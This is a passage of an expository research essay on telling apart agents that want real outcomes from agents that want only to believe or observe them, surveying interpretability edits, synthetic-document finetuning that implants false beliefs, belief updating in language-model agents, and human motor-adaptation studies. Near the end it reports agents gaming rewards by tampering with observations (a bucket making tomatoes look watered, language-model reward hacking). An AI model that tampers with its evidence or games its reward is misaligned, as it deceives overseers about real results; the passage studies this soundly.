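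These experiments give strong evidence about belief but little about goals. Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves in random games, and no position is better or worse for it than another. It also never acts on a board and sees the result, so it has no chance to correct a board that has gone wrong.

Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games. For both versions, they edited each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move changed. In the version trained on random games, the squares that mattered were nearly always those that made the move legal. In the championship version, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect of expert play. This doesn't show that the championship version has the goal of winning, because a model can predict the moves of people who want to win without having that goal itself.

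### Imaginary cheese in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a maze-solving network from the same project as the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin. The network receives a picture of the whole maze at each step. It was rewarded in training for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right corner region. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. It is more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese is nearer.

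About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or *channels*, each a coarse map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of these had high values where the cheese was. To check, they replaced the activations in those 11 channels with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore seem to carry mostly the cheese's location, with a little other information.

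Mini and colleagues then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a place of their choosing. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese from the maze, targeted each square in turn, and computed

P = (π₁ · π₂ · … · πₙ)^(1/n)

where πᵢ is the probability that the agent takes the i-th correct step on the shortest path to the target. P is thus a typical probability per step. In 13-by-13 mazes it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven.

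Neither figure is a success rate. An agent that took each correct step with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time. It was harder to redirect the agent to targets far from the route to the top-right corner.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that other parts of the network also track the cheese, but the edits might have been weaker just because they produced unnatural activations.

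They describe their edits as retargeting the agent's goal, but the edits can also be read as changing where the agent takes the cheese to be. Another of their experiments supports the second reading. They recorded the difference between the agent's activations with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted it from the activations while the agent was moving. In most of the mazes they show, the agent behaved as if someone had deleted the cheese from the picture. The same subtraction worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. An edit that weakened a general desire for cheese should have worked wherever the cheese was.

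The agent's behavior when it reaches the empty square is the most important evidence about its goal, but the measure P ends at that square. Until then, a world-directed goal and a representation-directed goal both lead the agent to the same place. When it arrives, its false belief produces a failed prediction, because the cheese isn't there and the episode continues. An agent that wants cheese and registers its absence has a reason to look elsewhere.

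This network would be a poor subject for that test. It computes every move from the current picture, so if the experimenters stopped editing when it arrived, the false belief would vanish at the next step. If they kept editing, the picture could not correct the representation, and an agent with either goal would have reason to stay. Reaching the cheese also ended every training episode, so the network never had to choose a move afterwards, and standing still or wandering off might only reflect that lack of training. A better subject would have a memory that experimenters could edit just once.

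### Edits to a plan

An agent may also go to the wrong place because someone has edited its plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back. The agent learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in means of planning. It sees the whole board and carries a memory from step to step.

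Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Drawn on the board as arrows, the answers formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately, which suggests that it used the time to improve its plan.

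The researchers built levels with a short solution and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short one. They then added the probe's "never" vector to the activations for squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size.

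| Layer edited | Agent takes a longer path | Same, with random vectors | Agent pushes a box the longer way | Same, with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure covers 200 levels, though these were rotations and reflections of 25 originals. The results for random vectors varied widely between sets. Even so, the difference is large in the third layer, and the arrows clearly influence what the agent does.

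The agent still solved the puzzles, so it must have kept a fairly accurate representation of the boxes and targets. An equivalent edit to the courier would send it to room G by the back corridor, whereas a belief edit would send it to room H.

A single journey may not show whether an edit changed an agent's beliefs or only its plan. A Sokoban agent that represented a wall across the short route would also take the long one, and a courier might go to H because the edit put H in its plan, even if it did not represent a crate there. A change of belief should affect more than one action. If the courier represents the crate as being in H, it should head for H from any starting point and predict that the camera in H will show a crate. An edit that only altered its route should not change that prediction.

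### Memories from another agent, and from a laboratory

Experimenters don't have to find a belief inside a network if they replace the whole memory. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that could sense only their own movement to reach given coordinates in simulated copies of real houses. The agents reached the target 95% of the time, often by following walls, and scored 62.9% for path efficiency, where 100% means always taking the shortest path.

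When an agent reached its target, the researchers copied its memory into a second agent at the original starting point and gave it the same target. They modelled this on an experiment in which a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it hidden food, and the chimpanzee later took shortcuts to collect the food. The second agent also took shortcuts, with an efficiency of 85.0%.

Only part of this improvement came from what was in the memory. Second agents that started with a blank memory, or with one that an untrained network had produced along the same route, scored about 13 points lower than those with the real transplant. This gap is a fairer measure of what the first agent's experience contributed. The transplant helped just as much when the second agent had to make the journey in reverse, so the memory contained more than a list of turns.

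The transplanted memory was true, and the researchers had trained the second agent to use such memories. A memory from a different house would create a false belief, and the agent should then turn towards doorways that don't exist. Collisions would soon give it evidence of the mistake. A simple probe of an agent's memory could detect with 98% accuracy whether its last move had hit something.

Neuroscientists have given mice something closer to a false memory. In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (2013), Ramirez, Liu and colleagues labelled brain cells that were active while a mouse explored one box. They later reactivated those cells with light while giving the mouse mild electric shocks in a second box. The mouse then froze in the first box, where it had never received a shock. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (2020), Robinson,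 Häusser and colleagues targeted *place cells*, which fire when an animal is at a particular location. Stimulating just a few of them biased what mice did in a virtual corridor where they had learned the location of a reward. Both experiments show that artificially triggered brain activity can guide behaviour as experience does. But freezing is also a conditioned fear response, so it is weak evidence of a belief about where the shocks happened.

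### False facts that last

Edits to activations usually last only as long as the experimenter keeps making them. *Synthetic document finetuning* puts a false belief into a language model's weights, the settings that training adjusts, so the belief lasts. Researchers use a language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, from an imaginary world where the false claim is true, and then train the target model on them.

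In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a model holds such beliefs. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible recent events, and others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. They compared training on synthetic documents, a persuasive prompt (the best of 20), and a technique that directly rewrites facts in the network's weights. For each method, they tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally like something true.

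Directly rewriting the weights did poorly throughout. Prompting did well on related tasks. For example, a model told that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F would use that temperature in code for a smart oven. But prompted models often abandoned the claim when the researchers told them to reason from first principles or had another model argue against it. Models trained on documents mostly kept the claim, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model to accept it. Letting one of them reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens (word fragments), made little difference.

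Beliefs in the absurd claims were more fragile. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Either test alone would have given the wrong impression of what this model believed.

The internal evidence also depended on the test. A standard probe for truth classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same for prompted models, whose belief gave way under questioning, so passing this probe is not enough to show that a manipulation changed the belief. Slocum and colleagues then trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. These detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's training data ended. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved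 a claim, because the synthetic documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary text and the probes may have detected that difference.

Each new belief normally requires its own round of training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe anything placed between special tags in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about false claims, with the tagged claim placed before each document. They then tested it on claims that were not in its training data. On simple questions, the original model answered as though the claim were true, without mentioning the tag, 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

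The model gave up these beliefs more easily than those from separate training when a user pushed back, and it sometimes cited the tag as its source. Sutradhar and Roger reduced this by rewarding the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the tag. They acknowledge that this makes their main measure of belief harder to trust, because they trained the model to score well on it.

They therefore also looked for words such as "false" and "mistaken" in a readout of the model's intermediate activations. These words came up much more than usual when the original model processed an answer based on a false claim, but in the trained model they came up no more than they did for true claims. This is better evidence than the answers alone, though it would miss any doubt the model represents in some other way.

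*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that checking whether a language model holds an implanted belief is much the same problem as checking whether it holds any other belief. The model may be role-playing someone who believes the claim, or may believe it only in some contexts. An experimenter who implants a belief about a crate should therefore measure that belief during the delivery task, not in a separate interview.

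### Choosing what the agent gets wrong

The agents acted on edited representations much as an agent acts on an outdated memory after a hidden change. In both cases, the action alone isn't evidence for one goal over the other. Editing allows a wider range of mistakes, because it can give the agent a belief that was never true, or even one that couldn't be true, whereas a hidden change usually leaves it with a belief that used to be true.

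This would help with the all-or-nothing goal described earlier, which the courier meets whenever its confidence that the crate is in G is at least 0.9. Such a courier should refuse to check when its confidence is just above 0.9 and give up a great deal to check when it is just below. An experimenter could try to set the confidence to 0.92 in some runs and 0.88 in others without showing the courier anything new. Calibration would be the hard part, because an activation isn't itself a probability. The experimenter would have to measure the courier's confidence separately, perhaps from its choices among bets on the crate's location.

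An edit could also change what the courier believes it can do. The two goals can lead to different actions once the courier thinks it can give itself a false belief. Suppose synthetic documents convinced it that a certain command rewrites its memory, although the command does nothing. If the courier then found the crate in H, it would have to choose between fetching the crate and giving the command, and the experimenter could observe the choice without building a real way to tamper with its memory.

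For safety tests, researchers have already similarly trained models on documents to instil beliefs that create apparent opportunities for misbehaviour. Such training may not always be necessary. In Sutradhar and Roger's preliminary trials of such tests, their training brought no benefit because small models often already acted as if they believed an ordinary prompt.

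## What the agent does when it finds out: error correction and surprise

At disclosure, the agent learns that it has been acting on a mistake, as when the courier opens the door of room G and finds the room empty. Each view of the agent's goal predicts something about what it does next, but the predictions overlap considerably.

### Repair, and making up for lost time

A courier that wants the crate in G and one that wants to be confident that the crate is there will both go looking for it. Unless the second courier can deceive itself, they will also give up at the same point. Even very determined attempts to correct the error are therefore not evidence that a courier cares about the crate itself. The same goes for desert ants that search at length for a missing nest.

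How the courier treats the past can be more informative. Suppose the courier has to guard the crate until it has spent 100 hours in G, with a deadline at the end of the month. The courier counts 100 hours and returns to its charger. It then sees a reliable record showing that someone took the crate away for 20 of those hours and put it back. If the courier wants the crate to spend 100 hours in G, it is 20 hours short and goes back on guard. If its goal is instead to collect credit for each hour in which it believed at the time that the crate was in G, it keeps the credit for all 100 hours and stays at its charger.

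The experimenter can also run the test in reverse by revealing that the crate was in G during 20 hours that the courier had counted as lost. This guards against the possibility that the courier simply works harder after any bad news.

| What the courier wants 100 hours of | The crate was away for 20 hours that it had counted | The crate was in G for 20 hours that it had not counted |
|---|---|---|
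| The crate being in G | Guards for 20 more hours | Stops 20 hours sooner |
| Hours that it now believes the crate spent in G | Guards for 20 more hours | Stops 20 hours sooner |
| Hours in which it believed, at the time, that the crate was in G | Does nothing extra | Carries on as before |

The test rules out only the goal in the last row. A sceptic can always propose the goal in the row above instead, which would lead to the same behaviour as wanting the crate in G. The test also works only with the quota. If every hour counted equally and without limit, lost hours would give none of these couriers a new reason to act, because they would already have been guarding the crate for as long as it was worthwhile. And the experimenter would have to confirm that the courier keeps a count and revised it after seeing the record.

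### Surprise and the estimate of future reward

The courier's internal reaction to the empty room might seem more revealing than its actions. Surprise, the mismatch between what an agent predicted and what it observed, is easy to calculate for an agent that follows the belief-updating rule of Kaelbling and colleagues. The rule ends by rescaling the new probabilities, and the number it divides by is the chance that the agent had given to the observation:

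P(o | b, a) = Σₛ′ O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

A common measure of surprise is −log₂ of this number, in bits. It depends on the agent's belief b and its model of the world, T and O, but not on its reward or goal. Two couriers with the same belief and model will therefore be equally surprised by an empty room, even if their goals differ.

Suppose the courier is 95% confident that the crate is in G and looks through its camera, which is right 95% of the time. The courier gives a picture of an empty room a 9.5% chance, so that picture carries about 3.4 bits of surprise. If the courier had been 95% confident that the crate was elsewhere, a picture of the crate in G would have been just as surprising, even though it would have been good news.

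The agent's estimate of future reward does distinguish good news from bad. Many reinforcement-learning methods compute the change in this estimate at each step:

δ = r + γV(b′) − V(b)

Here r is the reward just received, V(b) and V(b′) are the estimates before and after the observation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. In the example, the picture of an empty room lowers the courier's confidence from 0.95 to 0.5. If having the crate in G is worth 1, and we ignore discounting and any chance of repair, the courier's estimate falls by 0.45. The unexpected picture of the crate raises the estimate by 0.45.

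A fall in the estimate shows that the crate's position affects the reward the courier expects. If someone had repainted room G, the courier should have been surprised without lowering its estimate. But the fall can't show whether the courier values the crate's position or its own confidence, since the estimate would be 0.45 with either goal. The estimate also may not reflect the courier's goal, because some training methods predict reward with a separate network, called a critic, which may play no part in choosing actions once training ends.

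The experimenter can learn more by choosing the news carefully. A record showing that the crate was away for 20 hours but is now back should lower a courier's estimate if it wants 100 real hours, but should not change the hour-by-hour believer's estimate. News that the camera will show the crate in G from now on, wherever the crate is, should raise a courier's estimate if it values the picture, but not if it values the crate.

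*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a belief corrected after a surprise can serve any goal. Its language-model agent predicts the outcome of each action before taking it. When the outcome contradicts the prediction, the agent forms hypotheses about how the environment works, and it relies on one only after further evidence from separate episodes supports it. In the paper's example, an agent expects a chemical to be stable up to 120°C, heats it to 100°C and finds that it has decomposed. The corrected belief is useful for making, shipping and storing the chemical. In simulated grid worlds, the agent recovered after the rules changed without warning. Wang and colleagues designed the system to keep its model of the environment separate from its pursuit of goals. Their system therefore shows that the two can be separate, but not that a trained network will keep them separate.

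People show signs of a similar separation. *Bridging event-related potentials with behavioral studies in motor learning* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviews recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. In one experiment, people reaching for a target found out either where a cursor had gone or only whether they had succeeded. A dip in voltage known as feedback-related negativity, which peaks about 200 milliseconds after feedback, followed reports of failure but not errors in the cursor's position. But we can't tell from this signal whether a person wanted to hit the target or to hear that they had hit it.

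### People who correct an error they know is meaningless

Research on reaching movements comes closest to separating the true outcome from the internal error signal. A person reaches for a target on a screen that hides their hand, and a cursor represents the hand. The experimenter rotates the cursor's path, for example by 45 degrees, so that a straight reach sends the cursor to one side. People compensate partly by deliberately aiming elsewhere and partly through *implicit adaptation*, a slow correction they make without intending to.

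These two processes can work against each other. Deng and colleagues describe an experiment in which the researchers told people about a 45-degree rotation and instructed them to aim 45 degrees the other way. The cursor went to the target at first, but people became steadily less accurate as they continued. Albert, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems*, give two equations that help to explain this:

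target error = r − (xᵢ + xₑ)

prediction error = r − xᵢ

The rotation is r, the deliberate change of aim is xₑ, and the implicit correction, which the person doesn't control, is xᵢ. The target error is the gap between the cursor and the target, while the prediction error is the gap between the cursor and the place where the person aimed. When r and xₑ are both 45 degrees and xᵢ is 0, the change of aim cancels the rotation, so the target error is zero, but the prediction error is still 45 degrees. If the prediction error then pushes xᵢ up to 10 degrees, the cursor misses the target by 10 degrees in the direction opposite to the rotation.

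In *clamped feedback* experiments, the cursor always travels at a fixed angle from the target, wherever the hand goes. The researchers explain this and ask people to ignore the cursor and reach straight for the target. Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2022) report in *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* that people's hands still drift away from the cursor, typically until they are 15 to 25 degrees off target. The drift makes the true outcome worse, since the hand was reaching the target at the start. The drift can't reduce the visible error either, because the cursor's angle is fixed.

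People in this experiment aim straight at the target, so the cursor misses the target and the point of aim by the same angle. To separate the two errors, Kim, Parvin and Ivry (2019) kept the cursor 3.5 degrees from the centre of the target and varied the target's size in *The influence of task outcome on implicit motor learning*. For one group of 16 people, the target was large enough to contain the whole cursor. For a second group, the cursor straddled the target's edge, and for a third, it missed the target.

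The drift was about 35% smaller late in training when the cursor landed inside the target. The 95% confidence interval for the difference from the group whose cursor missed was 2.8 to 16.8 degrees, so the size of the difference is uncertain. When the cursor straddled the target's edge, the drift was almost the same as when it missed. Kim and colleagues again found a reduction of about 35% in a second experiment with a smaller angle and nearly three times as many reaches to each target. People knew they had no control over the cursor, yet its landing in the target weakened the correction as if they had succeeded. The results did not fit models in which a hit simply reinforces the preceding movement. Kim and colleagues think that a hit may reduce learning from prediction error, or that a miss may drive a second implicit process.

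Other researchers move the target while the hand is moving toward it, so that the cursor hits a target it would have missed or misses one it would have hit. These *target jumps* change the target error without changing where the person aimed. Deng and colleagues report that in one such study, implicit learning improved when there were target errors, but not when the jump removed them. The researchers concluded that target error was both necessary and sufficient for implicit learning. A later study that combined target jumps with clamped feedback and different target sizes found that target error alone produced no implicit learning, but did affect how much people learned from prediction error. *Limb-related sensory prediction errors and task-related performance errors facilitate human sensorimotor learning* (2024) also combines clamped cursors with target jumps of 10 or 20 degrees, and argues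 that the two errors work through separate mechanisms.

Some corrections made during a movement are also more sensitive to reward than others. In *Sensorimotor feedback loops are selectively sensitive to reward* (2023), the prospect of reward strengthened the response of several arm muscles when the target jumped, but not when the cursor did. *Successful reinforcement history suppresses explicit and implicit error corrections* (2026) reports weaker corrections after a history of success, in experiments where the researchers controlled the size of the error. A small correction is therefore poor evidence that someone cares little about the outcome.

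### Which error drives the drift

Researchers still disagree about what implicit adaptation is correcting. The traditional answer is a visual error, e, which changes the hand's direction x from one reach to the next:

xₜ₊₁ = A · xₜ + K · e

K is the rate of learning, and A (below 1) is the share of the correction that survives to the next reach. Without forgetting, a constant error e would keep turning the hand for ever, as would Powers's simple control loop. With forgetting, the drift stops at K · e / (1 − A), where each reach adds as much correction as the person forgets. This formula predicts that doubling the cursor's angle will double the final drift, but Tsay and colleagues note that the final drift is about the same over a wide range of angles. Defenders of the visual account reply that people may learn proportionally less from large errors, or that the system may only be able to adapt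 so far.

Tsay and colleagues propose that the process corrects an error in where the hand feels to be. Seeing the cursor pulls the felt position of the hand towards it, by about 5 degrees in rotation experiments. The hand then moves the other way until it feels as if it is on the target. If they are right, the drift ends when the felt position matches the goal, even though the hand itself is in the wrong place. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Their account also does not easily explain why people who have lost their sense of limb position adapt about as much as other people.

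In *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation*, Szarka, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 21 people push on a fixed handle to move a cursor and 12 others make real reaches. Both groups saw the cursor clamped at 15 degrees. Push direction drifted by 40.8 degrees on average, and reach direction by only 11.9. The visual error was the same for both groups, so it can't explain the difference by itself. The hand on the handle never moved, so adaptation can't require feeling the hand arrive near the target. Szarka and colleagues suggest that the brain also predicts the result of a movement from the command it sends to the muscles.

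Albert and colleagues argue that in many settings, implicit adaptation and deliberate aiming both respond to the target error. In that case, the implicit correction should settle at

xᵢ = p · (r − xₑ)

where p depends on learning and forgetting. The more people change their aim, the less error remains for implicit adaptation to correct. Albert and colleagues applied this to earlier data in which the implicit correction stayed near 10 degrees for rotations of 20, 40 and 60 degrees. People had increased their deliberate correction by about 95% of each increase in rotation, so there was little extra error left over. When the researchers raised the rotation gradually for 37 new participants, deliberate aiming made up only about 56% of each increase, and the implicit correction grew. But they accept that prediction errors also matter in some experiments, particularly when the screen shows other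 landmarks besides the target.

Whichever error turns out to be responsible, one person can have two correcting processes with different targets. During clamped feedback, the person tries to reach the target, aiming at it as instructed, while implicit adaptation makes their movements drift in response to a signal they know is meaningless. Inferring the person's goal from that drift would therefore give the wrong answer.

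The courier could be built similarly, with a steering routine that turns the wheels whenever the crate looks off-centre in the camera and a planner that decides where the crate should go. If an experimenter rotates the camera and tells the courier, the planner might allow for the rotation while the steering routine keeps turning the wheels to centre the crate in the image. That would be good evidence about the steering routine, which behaves as Powers's theory predicts, but little evidence about the goal that the planner uses to choose between rooms.

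### When the agent receives the evidence and doesn't use it

So far, the courier has updated its belief when it saw the empty room. Language-model agents often don't. Wang and colleagues, whose work on belief inertia came up earlier, found their cases in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Some of the agents had learned from examples of expert behaviour and others by reinforcement learning. For each yes-or-no question q, the researchers compared the scores, ℓ, that the model gave to the two answers:

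β = [ℓ_yes(h, q) − ℓ_no(h, q)] − [ℓ_yes(∅, q) − ℓ_no(∅, q)]

Here h is the history of actions and observations, and ∅ is an empty history. The second bracket removes any general tendency to answer yes to that question. The researchers reversed the sign of β when the true answer was no, so a positive value always meant a correct belief. This adjusted β was still negative after the observation that should have corrected the belief.

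The measure seems to track what the agents think next. In a separate check of 100 cases, it agreed with the agent's next written reasoning 96% of the time when that reasoning implied "no" and 92% when it implied "yes". Wang and colleagues also deleted everything except the last two turns, which left the important observation easy to see. Belief inertia still appeared in 95% of the cases, so a long and crowded history did not cause it.

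The agents recovered when the researchers told them the true situation, which indicates that they had failed to use the first report. If an agent had kept searching for a knife after seeing one because it didn't care about getting the knife, telling it again where the knife was would not have helped. The added text may also have helped by drawing attention to the objects that mattered for the task.

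Wang and colleagues then had agents write down what they expected to see, compare it with what they saw, and state a revised belief. The language model DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded on 49.8% of tasks this way, against 46.3% when it had to reflect several times on its possible mistakes. The gap is small, but extra reasoning doesn't explain it, because the reflecting agent wrote more. The written comparison is only a rough measure of surprise, because the agent already has the new observation in its input when it writes down its expectation.

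Updating is harder when the new evidence contradicts the old belief only by implication. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios in which a user tells an assistant something that later stops being true. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. Each scenario came with three questions. The first was a direct question about whether the old fact still held. The second took the old fact for granted, for example by requesting a bicycle maintenance plan. The third was an ordinary request whose answer should depend on the change, such as help planning the week's commute.

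The best model they tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. Its results varied widely between questions:

| Question | New evidence about the same fact | New evidence about a related fact |
|---|---|---|
| Does the old fact still hold? | 92% | 69% |
| A request that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |
| A request that depends on the change | 71% | 55% |

Moving to a new city bears directly on whether the user's old address is still correct, whereas a broken leg affects cycling only indirectly. In the direct cases, the model usually answered correctly when asked whether the old fact was out of date, but it often complied with a request that assumed the fact still held. Some of these failures may come from deferring to the user rather than from a stale belief. Either way, the answer to a direct question doesn't reliably show which representation the model uses when it acts.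 An experimenter who asked the courier "Is the crate still in G?" and got the right answer would still not know whether its next delivery plan reflected that answer.

Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, a system that stores notes from past conversations and retrieves them for a language model. It retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the requests that assumed the old fact, but the model still answered 99% of those wrongly. One reason may be that LightMem rarely revised its notes. It usually found the old note that new evidence contradicted, but marked only 3.3% of those notes for updating. A prototype that decides which old notes are still valid as soon as new evidence arrives raised the score of a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, from 8.7% to 68%. The prototype scored only 32% and 43% on requests that depended on the change without mentioning it.

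### Not looking, not updating and not caring

An agent can also miss a change because it never checks. *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) tested agents running on GPT-4o mini in simulated environments that kept changing. An agent could look up the true value of any stored belief, but each lookup used one of a fixed number of steps. On tasks involving chains of software tools, agents that checked at regular intervals ended with 31.3% of their beliefs correct. Other agents chose what to check based on its importance to the task, its relevance to the next action, the time since the last check and the agent's stated uncertainty. They ended with 43.1% correct.

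Leaving stated uncertainty out of the choice raised accuracy to 48.8%, but task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. Checking beliefs takes effort away from the task, so an agent that leaves a belief unchecked may be pursuing its goal sensibly.

Relying on uncertainty alone also has a limit that Song and Cai express as a simple bound. Suppose an agent checks only those beliefs whose uncertainty exceeds some threshold. If E is the set of its false beliefs and C is the set of false beliefs below the threshold, the share of errors that it can find is at most

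1 − |C| / |E|

This agent would never check a belief it is confident in, so if it is confident in seven of its ten false beliefs, it can find at most three. A successful hidden change creates a confident false belief. A courier that strongly wants the crate in G could leave it in H for weeks because it is confident that the crate is already in G.

Suppose the courier opens the door, finds the room empty and returns to its charger. The experimenter can tell it that the crate is in H and watch what it does. If it now fetches the crate, it probably did nothing earlier because it had failed to update its beliefs. If it still does nothing, the experimenter needs a task that requires the courier to know where the crate is but not to want it in G. For example, a customer could ask the courier to lead the way to the crate. If the courier takes the customer to H and then goes back to its charger,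 it knows where the crate is and can get there. Indifference then becomes a much better explanation for its inaction, unless the courier has a goal, such as the hour-by-hour credit, that the discovery can't undo.

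## What the agent chooses when it can repair either the world or its own evidence

After a hidden change or a belief edit, only the experimenter knows that the courier's belief is false. The courier's choices reveal more about its goal when it knows in advance that one plan will put the crate in room G and another will only make the crate seem to be there, because the two goals rank those plans differently.

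### Fetching the crate or altering the camera

The earlier comparison between fetching the crate and rewriting memory also applies to the camera. Suppose the courier knows that the crate is in room H, and success is worth 1. Fetching the crate always works and subtracts 0.1, while hanging a photograph of the full room in front of the camera subtracts 0.02. Fetching is then worth 0.9 whether the courier wants the crate in G or wants the camera to show it there. Hanging the photograph is worth −0.02 to a courier that wants the crate in G and 0.98 to one that wants the camera to show it there.

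With these values, a single choice distinguishes an agent that cares only about the crate from one that cares only about the picture, but an agent might care about both. If it gives weight w to the crate and 1 − w to the picture, fetching is still worth 0.9 because it satisfies both, and hanging the photograph is worth 0.98 − w. The courier will hang the photograph only if w is below 0.08. Even a courier that gave the picture a weight of 0.9 would therefore fetch the crate, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it cared only about the crate.

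Raising the cost of fetching makes the test stricter. If fetching costs c and tampering costs t, the courier tampers when

w < c − t

With a fetching penalty of 0.5, any courier with w below 0.48 will hang the photograph. If the door to G is locked, nobody can return the crate, so the courier can only hang the photograph or do nothing, and any courier with w below 0.98 will hang it.

An agent may also refuse to tamper because it doubts that tampering will work. A courier that cared only about the picture, but gave the photograph a 90% chance of fooling the camera, would value using the photograph at 0.88 and fetch the crate instead.

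### Paying for a check, skipping it or avoiding it

In another version of the test, the courier doesn't yet know whether the crate has gone. It can make an effort to look, carry on without looking, or take steps to avoid finding out. Skipping a look that takes effort is weak evidence about its goal. The evidence is much stronger if the courier makes an effort to avoid finding out when looking would take none.

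Suppose a colleague is about to open the door to G, and the courier will see inside unless it accepts a penalty to keep the door shut. A courier that wants the crate in G should accept no penalty, since at worst it can ignore what it sees. A courier with the all-or-nothing goal from earlier meets its goal if it is at least 0.9 confident that the crate is in G. If its confidence is 0.95 and it can do nothing about a missing crate, seeing inside gives it a 5% chance of failing, so it should accept a penalty of up to 0.05 to keep the door shut.

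An agent may also skip a useful check because it suspects nothing. In Song and Cai's simulations, checking selectively improved the accuracy of agents' beliefs by only 3.8 percentage points on spatial tasks, much less than on the tool-based tasks described earlier. They suggest that an agent's stated uncertainty is a weaker guide when changes come from outside the agent. A lack of suspicion could explain why a courier skips a look, but not why it gives something up to prevent one.

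### Success the agent will never hear about

The courier can also choose in advance between real success that it will never learn of and false success that it will believe in, as in the earlier offer of a returned crate or a record that reads "in G". It must then forget making the choice, or it won't believe the false success. If both options take the same effort and the job then ends, a courier that wants the crate in G values real success at 1 and false success at 0, and one that wants to believe the crate is there assigns the reverse values.

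The courier has to make this choice before its memory changes, because a courier with a false memory of success will act as though the crate were safe, whichever goal it has. The experimenter can also add a small reward to one option at a time and increase it until the courier switches to that option, which measures how much it prefers the other.

Psychologists have studied a related choice by varying whether people who help someone will learn the result. *Altruism Reconsidered* (Smith, Keating and Stotland, 1989) proposed that people who feel empathy help partly for the pleasure of learning that the person is better off, and reported some support for this. *Empathic Joy and the Empathy-Altruism Hypothesis* (Batson and colleagues, 1991) found that people who felt strong empathy were no less willing to help when they expected no news. This is evidence that they weren't helping in order to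 hear good news. But a helper who expects no news can still be confident that the help will work, so the result doesn't rule out helping in order to gain that confidence.

Nozick's experience machine, to which Everitt and Hutter compared their two kinds of agent, comes closer to offering false success. Most of the students whom Weijers surveyed in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014) said they would not enter it. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010), De Brigard instead asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Most chose to stay when told their real life was in prison, and they were fairly evenly divided when told their real life was more pleasant. So people may be reluctant to enter partly because they prefer the life they already have. An experimenter could check for a similar bias in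 the courier by making real success the default in some runs and false success the default in others.

### Tomatoes that only look watered

Researchers have built simpler versions of the choice between repair and tampering for trained agents. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small grid in which an agent waters tomato plants by walking onto them. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent's reward is the number of plants that look watered, but one square contains a bucket that makes every plant look watered while the agent stands there. The researchers kept a separate score, hidden from the agent, for the plants that were actually watered.

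They trained agents with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. Both kinds of agent learned to use the bucket, so they earned high rewards but scored poorly on the hidden measure.

This looks like a goal about observations, but the agents may not have known that the bucket changed only what they saw. Leike and colleagues ask how an agent could tell the bucket from a sprinkler that really watered everything. An agent with a good memory could tell by stepping off the bucket square. After 50 steps without water, a wet plant has only a 22% chance of still being wet, so most of the plants would be dry, whereas a sprinkler would have kept them wet. These agents used networks with almost no memory, so they could hardly make that comparison.

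Language models have more general knowledge to apply to the task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four of them, without further training, on a text version of the grid. The prompts described the grid and the available actions, but not the objective or the reward.

| Model | Reward for plants that looked watered | Score for plants that were watered |
|---|---|---|
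| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |

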